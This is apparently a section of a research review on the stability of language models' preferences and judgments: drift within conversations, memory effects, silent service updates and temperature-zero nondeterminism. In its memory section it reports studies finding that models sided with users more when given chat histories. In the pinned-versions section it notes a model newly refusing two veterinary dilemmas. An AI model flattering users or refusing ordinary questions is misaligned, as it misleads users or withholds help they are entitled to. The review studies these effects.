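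### Drift within a conversation

A model can give nearly the same answers in every new conversation and still change its answers during a long one. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues measured both kinds of stability in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026). They had models play patients from five published case descriptions and fill in a clinical questionnaire scored from 0 to 6.

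In the first experiment, each of six models answered up to 50 times per condition in separate conversations. Scores typically varied by 2 to 4 per cent of the average for five of the models, and by 7.7 per cent for GPT OSS. For 30 per cent of the combinations of question and condition, a model gave the same score in every run.

In the second experiment, five of the models each had a nine-exchange conversation with a listener who offered no opinions. The models filled in the questionnaire after the third, sixth and ninth exchanges. Between the third and the ninth, the scores of four models rose by 0.08 to 0.22 points, while GPT OSS's score fell slightly, possibly by chance. The increases are about as large as the ordinary variation between runs, so detecting them reliably requires averaging over many runs.

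There may have been more drift than the questionnaire could measure. Models already gave scores near the maximum on questions about body shape and weight, so those scores had little room to rise. Most of the increase was in questions about restricting food. The models also exaggerated the severity of the published cases from the start, by 0.7 to 1.8 points on average.

All of this measures how consistently a model plays the role of an assigned patient. A model with no preferences of its own could do that perfectly, and a change in how it plays the patient wouldn't necessarily change the advice it gives about money.

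Some of the same researchers tried to stop such drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns in which four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Repeating the full description of the student reduced the estimated rate of drift by 35 to 38 per cent, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22 to 27 per cent. A second model that monitored the conversation and wrote specific corrections reduced it by 87 per cent. The last figure probably overstates the method's effect, because the monitor received scores from the same questionnaire that the researchers used to judge success.

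Leins and colleagues also point to earlier findings that models keep giving answers that fit their persona when questioned directly, but drift from it in their unprompted behaviour. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models playing people with severe ADHD gave themselves average scores of 28 to 30, while observers scored them at 19 to 21. If time preferences behave the same way, a choice list at turn 28 could produce the original switching point even though the model's advice had become less patient, so a researcher would have to examine the advice as well as the list.

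Models also change their stated opinions when they aren't playing a character. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question before and after a long task. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed its position in 54.7 per cent of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9 per cent. When the other model instead tried to persuade GPT-5 with information, GPT-5 changed its position in 72.7 per cent of cases.

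Reading had a smaller effect. The researchers gave models political texts of up to 80,000 words, then asked them again about subjects such as gun control. Grok 4 changed its answer 27.2 per cent of the time and GPT-5 13.5 per cent.

These percentages count every changed answer, including any that would have changed if the researchers had just asked again. Such changes were probably rare for GPT-5 on the political questions, because it changed only 1.7 per cent of its answers when it searched for material itself instead of reading an assigned text. Their share is harder to judge for the debate questions, because the researchers chose safety questions on which the paired models initially disagreed, and models may answer those less consistently.

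Some of the changes may also be reasonable. A good argument should sometimes change a model's stated preference, just as Strack and Taubinsky's diners could sensibly change their orders after learning how full they were. But if someone asks about a loan at the end of a long conversation, the answer may depend partly on what came before.

### Memory carried into a new session

Memory features carry this history into later conversations. According to *PersistBench* (2026), a test of when models should disregard old memories, the software stores short statements about the user, such as facts and preferences. The simplest systems insert all of these statements before the first question of every new session. Others retrieve only the statements that seem relevant.

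In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested how real chat histories affect sycophancy. Over two weeks, 38 people used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, sending about 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal disputes, with and without this history, and checked whether each reply found any fault with the user. They supplied the history either as the conversation itself or as a short memory profile.

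With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with the user 45 per cent more, Claude Sonnet 4 33 per cent more and GPT 4.1 Mini 16 per cent more. GPT 5.1 didn't change significantly with either the profile or the conversation. Llama 4 Scout didn't change significantly with the profile, but became 25 per cent more agreeable with the conversation. An invented conversation that had nothing to do with the user also made it 15 per cent more agreeable, so knowledge of the user can't explain all of its shift. *Recalling Too Well* (2026), which tested three popular memory systems, likewise concludes that such systems may make models more likely to tell users what they want to hear.

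None of these experiments asked about delayed payments, but memory could plausibly affect the answers. A note that the user is saving for a house is a good reason to recommend waiting for a larger sum. A note that the user enjoys spontaneous purchases might lead a model that flatters users to recommend the $100 now, whether or not that is good advice. If the software saved either note between June and July, the model's switching point could change even if its weights didn't.

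Seeing its earlier answers can also make a model look more consistent than it is. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then gave them a chance to revise. The researchers either showed the model its original answer or replaced it with "xx". They also varied whether a fictitious second model agreed, disagreed or gave no advice. Across the advice conditions, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when the original was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. It never changed its answer when the original was visible and it received no advice.

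When the researchers replaced the model's answer to an easy question, which of two numbers was even, with the wrong one, the model rejected it 74.5 per cent of the time, so it wasn't simply copying the answer it saw. The visible answer also had to be presented as the model's own to have an effect. When the researchers said it came from another model, the model being tested changed its answer about as often as when the answer was hidden.

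A choice between $100 now and $105 in a week has no correct answer that would lead the model to revise an earlier choice. If a model has no preference and picks each option half the time, its choices in June and July will agree half the time. If a memory feature records the June choice and the model always repeats it, they will agree every time, although the model still has no preference. Besides inserting a false record, a researcher could check for this by presenting the true record as another model's answer. If agreement then falls to the level found with no record, the model had been repeating its earlier answer because it was its own.

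### What a model says and what it does

Memory and history affect a model's actions as well as its answers, and its actions may not match the preferences it states. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about general principles, then gave them specific choices where those principles should apply. For example, they asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the matching scenarios, a self-driving car could swerve to avoid five pedestrians but would hit one or two other people.

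For each principle, the researchers compared how often a model endorsed it with how often the model chose the matching option. The average gap was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model would have a gap of 0.37 if, for example, it endorsed a principle 90 per cent of the time but followed it in 53 per cent of scenarios. The researchers note that anyone using a web interface must start a new chat for each prompt.

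Although Gu and colleagues call the specific choices revealed preferences, the models were only saying what they would do. Some of the gaps may not be contradictions. Someone can accept one death to save five and hesitate at two. Gu and colleagues also ask a model whether people in general value looks over money in a partner, then ask it to choose a partner as "Peter". A model can answer those two questions differently without contradicting itself.

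Geng and colleagues came closer to measuring action by giving models simulated tools, where choosing a tool implied an opinion. A model that favoured veganism might pick a vegan restaurant. After the debates, GPT-5's actions changed in 40.6 per cent of cases and its stated positions in 54.7 per cent. Claude 4 Sonnet's actions changed more often than its stated positions, at 40.0 per cent compared with 24.9 per cent. During persuasion, stated positions changed in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A researcher who only asks for a model's opinion again could therefore miss much of the change in what it does.

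Economists can also infer a discount factor from a series of decisions, without asking about delayed payments. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve paper, did this with a simulated job search. A job-seeker receives a series of wage offers and must decide whether to accept one or wait for a better one. Waiting gives up income now for a chance of more later, so the offers a model rejects are some evidence of how patient it is.

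A simple invented case shows how. Suppose an unemployed person with no other income gets one offer a month, equally likely to pay $2,000 or $4,000 a month, and keeps any accepted job forever. Rejecting $2,000 pays off only if the monthly discount factor, δ, is above 2/3. More generally, if the chance of the better offer is p, the threshold is

δ = 1/(1 + p)

With a 10 per cent chance of the better offer, the threshold rises to 0.91. A model that accepts $2,000 might therefore be impatient, or it might just think the better offer is unlikely. Unless the researcher knows what the model expects, the estimated discount factor can be badly wrong.

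Cook and colleagues found that models' choices in the job search were harder to explain with any consistent set of preferences than their choices in simpler games about dividing money. In those games, most models favoured equal splits, and changing the description of the game reliably made them more selfish. Steering the models worked less well in the job search. One possible reason is that the search requires planning. A model that considers only the current month will accept any paid job, so it will look extremely impatient even if it would value future income highly after considering it.

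Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, published a method that separates these explanations. It fits five features of a model's decisions at once, together with what the model values:

- how much weight it gives to later rounds (δ)
- how often it looks only one step ahead (ω)
- how closely its choices follow the values it assigns to the options
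- how strongly it tends to repeat its last action
- how often it chooses at random.

Discounting and short planning can lead to the same choice in a single decision, but their effects differ when the later reward grows. Suppose an action costs 2 points now and returns 3 in the next round. An agent with a δ of 0.5 values the return at 1.5 and always refuses. A second agent doesn't discount but looks only one step ahead in 40 per cent of its decisions, so it refuses 40 per cent of the time. If the return rises to 6, the first agent values it at 3 and always accepts, while the second still refuses 40 per cent of the time. Real choices are noisier than this, and the researchers warn that different combinations of the five features can explain the same data.

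They tested the method on three models in games about sharing costs, preventing a collective loss and managing a common resource. They also gave the models 15 tests, ten established and five new, of preferences about other people's earnings, inequality and the environment. Preferences estimated from those tests didn't consistently predict what the models did in the games, but estimates from one game helped to predict choices in the others. So the models' behaviour had some stable structure that the tests didn't capture.

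The 15 tests didn't cover delayed rewards, and the games lasted at most five rounds, so the results don't show whether a choice list predicts patience in a long task. The δ in these games is also a discount per round, not per week. But the method could help with tasks like the marshmallow experiment, where a model that says "I wait" at step 12 may value the second marshmallow or may just be repeating its last 11 replies. Researchers could distinguish the two by varying the size of the final reward, since only a model that cared about it would wait more often for five marshmallows than for two.

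## The same questions asked over days and months

Even with memory off, a model's answers can change from one date to another. Several researchers have looked for such changes by sending the same questions to deployed systems on many dates. In the studies described here, the questions were about presidents, elections and moral dilemmas, or were problems with right answers. The results give an idea of how much change to expect between two dates, but they don't measure time preference, because none of the questions involved delayed rewards.

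### Thirty days of judgments

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) tested five chatbot configurations twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026: Mistral's Vibe, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at its High and Max effort settings. Each time, every configuration scored 40 actions by US presidents, such as the Affordable Care Act, from −5 to +5 for their effect on Americans' long-term flourishing over 50 years. It also scored 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. The study collected 16,500 judgments in all. Such scores must involve some weighing of sooner effects against later ones, and Vasilyev suggests that discounting the later ones might be appropriate. But the prompt set no discount rate, and we can't infer one from the scores.

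Vasilyev used the ordinary chat interfaces, where a user can't pin a model version or see the system prompt. Vasilyev did two runs a day, one immediately after the other, each in a new temporary chat. The items were in a new random order each day, but both of that day's runs used the same order, so their prompts were identical.

To measure drift, Vasilyev compared scores for the same item d days apart:

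drift(d) = average of |score on day t + d − score on day t|

The average covers every available day t, every item and all four ways to pair a run from day t with a run from d days later. Suppose a chatbot rates an action +3 twice on Monday, then +3 and +2 on Tuesday. The four differences are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the drift over one day is 0.5. When d is zero, the formula compares only the two runs from the same day, which gives the repeat-run noise. Upward and downward changes can't cancel, because the formula ignores their direction.

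| Scores compared, presidential actions | Average difference in points |
|---|---|
| Same system, same day | 0.27 to 0.39 (Mistral 0.55) |
| Same system, consecutive days | 0.08 to 0.20 more than on the same day |
| Same system, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62 (Mistral about 1.0) |
| Different systems, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 (the two Opus settings 0.38) |

Most of the change appeared within a day. For every system except Mistral, answers given 25 days apart differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than answers given one day apart. For the reform scores, the increase was smaller or zero. Except with Mistral, waiting almost a month changed a chatbot's judgment less than switching to another company's chatbot did.

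Vasilyev attributes the first-day jump to the new order of the items. One more day of news can hardly change a verdict on a law passed years ago, and the jump appeared in every system. It depended little on how far an item had moved, so the new order seems to have affected the answers as a whole rather than favouring early or late positions. This explanation is probably right, but the design can't fully separate the effect of a new order from that of a new day. The two runs on one day were only minutes apart, so they may have shared temporary conditions in the serving system that had changed by the next day. A third run each day, with the items reshuffled, would have settled the question.

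The typical shifts in scores are somewhat larger than the slow growth in disagreement afterwards. If most scores fall on two neighbouring values, the extra disagreement between dates is the square of the shift, as it was for choices between two payments. Growth of 0.06 to 0.14 then corresponds to typical shifts of about 0.24 to 0.37 points per action.

The drift also varied between actions. After 25 days, a quarter of the actions had drifted by more than 0.6 to 0.7 points, even with Mistral excluded. Changes of sign were rare. Two runs on the same day gave an action opposite signs in less than 1 per cent of cases for the Claude models, 2.3 per cent for Mistral and almost 4 per cent for Gemini. For a few actions, the answers varied in sign much more. Across all systems and days, the expansion of humanitarian entry and asylum under Biden got a positive score in 54 per cent of responses, a negative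 one in 29 per cent and zero in the rest. The choice of items therefore affects how stable chatbots' judgments appear, and tracking only the Affordable Care Act might make them look very stable.

### Three changes behind the same names

Vasilyev found three occasions when a service itself seemed to change during the month.

The first involved Sonnet 5. Every day, Vasilyev asked the Claude models for their knowledge cutoff, the date their training data ends. Sonnet usually answered January 2026, but on six days between 18 and 24 September it answered August 2026. On those days its comments were about 16 per cent longer, it rated the reforms as less beneficial (3.41 instead of 3.67), and it gave presidential actions a score of zero about twice as often.

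Vasilyev used a permutation test to check that this wasn't luck. Leaving out one day on which Sonnet gave both dates, there were 29 days, from which six can be chosen in 475,020 ways. For comment length, fewer than one in 10,000 of those choices produced a difference as large as the real one. The test treats the days as interchangeable, but the six days were close together, so a slow drift in the answers could look like a sudden change. However, on 22 September, in the middle of the episode, Sonnet reported January again, and its comments and its ratings of how contested the reforms were returned to normal for that day. A slow drift would be unlikely to produce that reversal. A model's report of its own cutoff is unreliable, but here it changed together with the answers, which suggests that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

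Mistral's change was larger and permanent. On 27 September the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its chat service and renamed the incognito mode. A day later the separate Think option disappeared. The average size of Mistral's scores, ignoring their sign, fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. Its comments on the actions became almost three times as long. Its answers also became more consistent, with the difference between the two daily runs falling from 0.66 to 0.46 points. On every day after the move, confidence was lower and comments were longer than on any day before it.

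This one jump explains most of the steady rise in Mistral's drift. It falls between the two dates in only one of the 29 pairs of consecutive days, but in seven of the 23 pairs a week apart and in every pair 16 days apart or more. Averaging over pairs therefore makes a single jump look like gradual change. A plot of the daily averages shows the jump directly.

The third change would have been the hardest for a user to notice. On five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September, both Opus settings became more neutral. They gave a score of zero to more actions than usual: 8 per cent at the High setting and 14 per cent at Max, compared with 0.2 to 2.5 per cent on other days. Their confidence fell by about half a point, and words such as "uncertain" became about twice as common in their comments. The comments stayed the same length, and Opus reported the same knowledge cutoff throughout. The two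 settings changed together, so the cause was probably something they shared rather than the amount of reasoning. The change ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, although Vasilyev kept using Opus 5. Anthropic's published system prompt for the model did not change during the month, and the cause is unknown.

Vasilyev chose the five days after looking at the data, so a test comparing them with the rest would exaggerate the evidence. Vasilyev therefore compared all nine days before the release with the 21 days from the release onward, a split that did not depend on the data. Four of the nine earlier days were ordinary, which should weaken any difference, but 11 of the 12 measures still differed significantly.

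Short episodes like this can mislead anyone who asks on only two dates. A researcher who picked two of the 30 days at random would have had a 29 per cent chance of including exactly one of the five unusual Opus days. The researcher could then have reported that Opus had changed its judgments over the month, although it was back to normal within a week.

### Pinned versions

Pinning a version may not prevent such changes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports that Anthropic describes the Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifier as a fixed snapshot, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change and cause "minor differences".

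Huang asked models about moral dilemmas in several forms, such as whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it. A model with a settled view should answer yes to one and no to the other. Huang measured departures from this consistency on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no bias. Sonnet 4.6 received matched prompts in June and seven weeks later, in August. With reasoning off, the effect of the printed order of the options shrank from −0.176 to −0.091. The bias from changing "approve" to "oppose" was −0.273 on both dates.

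The first figure is based on 11 matched groups of questions, so it is an imprecise estimate of the fall, although two larger comparisons showed falls of 41 to 48 per cent. The model also changed in other ways. At the low reasoning setting, it reasoned before answering in 59 per cent of runs in June and in none in August. It also began refusing to answer two dilemmas about veterinary care.

Huang concludes that the behaviour changed while the recorded model identifier did not, and leaves the mechanism open. The prompts passed through a command-line program that adds its own text, which was the same in June and August except for version stamps and the date. In the experiments described earlier, a new date alone could change answers, so the date might also explain some of the change in the order effect. It is less likely to explain why reasoning disappeared completely at the low setting, which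 looks more like a change of policy in the serving system.

Whatever the cause, if a choice list always shows the payments in the same order, a weaker bias towards one position could be mistaken for a change in patience. If Huang's study had reported only the steady figure of −0.273, readers could not have known that the bias had weakened.

Huang also reran identical prompts on three other systems, taking one new answer per prompt at a temperature of 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5 per cent of the time after four weeks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8 per cent of the time after two weeks, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so 85.6 per cent of the time after three to 14 days. Noise alone could explain Luna's result, because two answers from a model that gives its usual answer 92 per cent of the time would match about that often. Luna's average position on the dilemmas moved by only 0.001, but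 a measure of contradictory answers shifted by 0.17 on one control question whose wording was identical both times.

### A rerun that gave exactly zero

Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports a much more dramatic change in a pinned version of GPT-4o. Here GPT-4o acted as a judge, and its preferences between answers trained another program:

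1. The program picks one of 11 strategies, such as reasoning from first principles, and a second model answers a task using it.
2. GPT-4o compares that answer with one that reasons step by step, and says which is better.
3. The program makes a winning strategy more likely next time and a losing one less likely.

Liu ran this on text tasks, then continued the training on visual tasks, starting from the resulting strategy weights. A coupling coefficient measures how far the final weights differ from those of a program trained on visual tasks alone, and it is zero if the earlier training made no difference. In May 2026, the coefficient averaged 1.18 over eight runs, ranging from 0.74 to 1.74. In June, Liu repeated the protocol using a model with the same version name, and all eight runs gave exactly zero.

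Liu calls a silent update to GPT-4o the only plausible explanation. The eight runs on each date rule out luck, since if the date made no difference, the chance that all eight May results would exceed all eight June results is one in 12,870. But the eight June runs went through the same intermediary service, api2d, and a single fault there could have affected all of them, so as evidence about the cause they are closer to one observation than to eight.

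The exact zeros are also suspicious. The program picks strategies at random, so even a judge with no preferences should leave two sets of weights slightly different, and Liu's random judge did produce uneven weights. The simplest explanation for eight exact zeros is that the weights never moved, which might happen if the judge's replies were missing or unreadable. A separate test in the same paper supports this explanation. GPT-4o produced no spread in the weights and an accuracy of zero, and Liu excluded the result as a data artefact.

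A later rerun is evidence against a lasting update. On 27 June, Liu requested the same version of GPT-4o through another service, DMXAPI, and strong coupling returned. Coupling averaged 1.25 over five runs with the original training rule and 1.01 over five with a modified one, and none of the ten runs gave zero. It is unclear how directly Liu reached OpenAI's servers, because the paper describes a DMXAPI run as a replication on the official API but elsewhere reports that nobody attempted an official replication. A temporary change at OpenAI is still possible, but a problem at the first intermediary, or in how the program handled its replies, seems at least as likely.

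### Series that run for weeks or months

People have worried about unannounced changes to chatbots since the first popular ones. In a much-cited paper, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 per cent in March 2023 to 51 per cent in June. Two measurements can show that something changed, but it takes a longer series to show whether the change was sudden or gradual.

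Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, collected one of the largest sets of model answers to repeated questions. They queried 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024, using 573 questions with 22 variations each. Some questions concerned developments in the campaign. Others, such as how the election process works, had answers that should have stayed the same throughout, so a change in those answers suggests a cause in the system rather than in the news.

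The answers were free text, so the researchers converted each one into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured how far each day's answer was from the average answer to that question. This distance reflects changes in wording as well as opinion, and it has no natural unit.

The series contained sudden steps on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The October step occurred because the researchers had requested GPT-4o by its general name, which OpenAI moved from the May version to the August version at about that time. They found no explanation for the other two. The 3 September step affected several Claude and GPT models but not Gemini 1.0 Pro. A change in the researchers' own software would explain this better than simultaneous updates by two rival companies, particularly as the researchers had pinned at least two of the Claude models to fixed versions. The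 study also switched to a different version of a Perplexity model that day, though this doesn't prove that the researchers changed anything else.

The steps were also smaller than they might sound. Before 3 September, when asked for each candidate's share of the vote by gender, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically began by saying that an accurate prediction was impossible. Afterwards, it typically began with an apology and then declined to predict. A difference like that would not have shown up in a choice between two payments.

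The study also contains a case of false stability. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search seemed unchanged by the steps that affected the version without it. To save money, Cen and colleagues had cut off replies after 128 tokens, and many of the search version's replies ended while it was still restating the question. These replies looked alike because they contained no answer. An analysis of a choice list could also show false stability if it recorded a default value for every incomplete reply.

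In *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues (2026) put political questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude every week for 36 weeks. According to Vasilyev's summary, the answers drifted slightly to the right and became more hedged, and the political shifts often coincided with new releases. Much of this drift may therefore have come from companies replacing one model with another under the same product name. Such replacements can change the advice a user gets from the same chatbot between January and September, but they don't show that a particular model's preferences changed.

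Replacing a model also makes old results hard to check. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares conversations held with Grok 3 in February 2026 to the same conversations held with Grok 4.3 in July. In February, Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 per cent of its answers to the first question and to the first message pressing it to answer. By the time of the analysis, nobody could query Grok 3. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues for daily or weekly monitoring across many topics because researchers can't go back and collect answers they didn't save.

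Testing a model often isn't enough to show whether it has changed. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested most of its 16 models once a day from 17 to 31 August 2026 on about 100 short problems with right answers. Accuracy went up and down with no consistent trend for any model, and the rankings changed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 17 August and lower on 23 and 26 August, but their averages were 73 and 72 per cent, so one or two different answers could reverse their order. No model was tested twice on the same day, so there is no measure of noise to compare the daily changes with. *GardenBench* treats the fluctuations as signs that models may improve and degrade after release, but the data aren't enough to establish this. There is better evidence from a trial run in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol's results seemed to worsen within days, and OpenAI reported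 on 29 July that it had changed the model after release.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Cen and colleagues set the temperature to zero for the models without search, but those models' answers still varied from day to day, Gemini 1.0 Pro's more than Claude 3 Haiku's. The researchers ruled out sampling, news and model updates as causes and found no other explanation. The computation itself is a likely source of the variation.

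A computer stores most numbers to a limited precision and rounds after each step, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts from 1.00, each addition gives 1.004, which it rounds back to 1.00, so the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01. Real systems keep more digits, but they perform billions of such operations for each token.

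The order of the additions can change between two identical requests. To save time, a provider processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can affect how the hardware divides up the sums. The two requests may also run on different types of chip. Żatuchin cites work that names all three causes: floating-point arithmetic (the rounding just described), batching and hardware. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, adds faults in the sampling software and misconfigured servers.

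These differences are tiny and usually don't change which token is most likely, but they can when two tokens are almost tied. If the model replies with a single letter, this matters only when the two options are nearly equal, as they are around a switching point. If it reasons first, any token in the reasoning could change, and each change can affect the tokens after it. If each token had a one in 10,000 chance of changing, about 5 per cent of 500-token replies would diverge somewhere, though many of those would still reach the same choice.

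Nicholson measured how much wording varies by repeating prompts 20 or 30 times at temperature zero. GPT-4o mini, accessed through OpenAI's API, gave about five to seven distinct replies per prompt, equal to 24 per cent of the number of runs. A small Llama model on a local machine gave two or three, or 9 per cent. Nicholson interprets the 24 per cent as different output about a quarter of the time, but it counts distinct replies, not how often each one appeared. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the API, because the two models differ. The replies shared most of their words, so few of the differences may have affected the meaning.

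Differences in wording can still change the results. Vasilyev cites one study in which accuracy at temperature zero varied by up to 15 per cent between runs, and another in which three chatbots answered prompts based on disinformation about the war in Ukraine. In the second study, repeating a prompt in a new chat changed the accuracy of the answer for up to 53 per cent of prompts. Chat interfaces usually don't let users set the temperature, and routing and web search can add more variation.

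Researchers who run a model themselves can remove most of this noise. According to work that Nicholson cites, local models can reproduce their answers exactly if the researcher fixes the random seed, the batch size and the sampling settings. With a provider's model, the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service.
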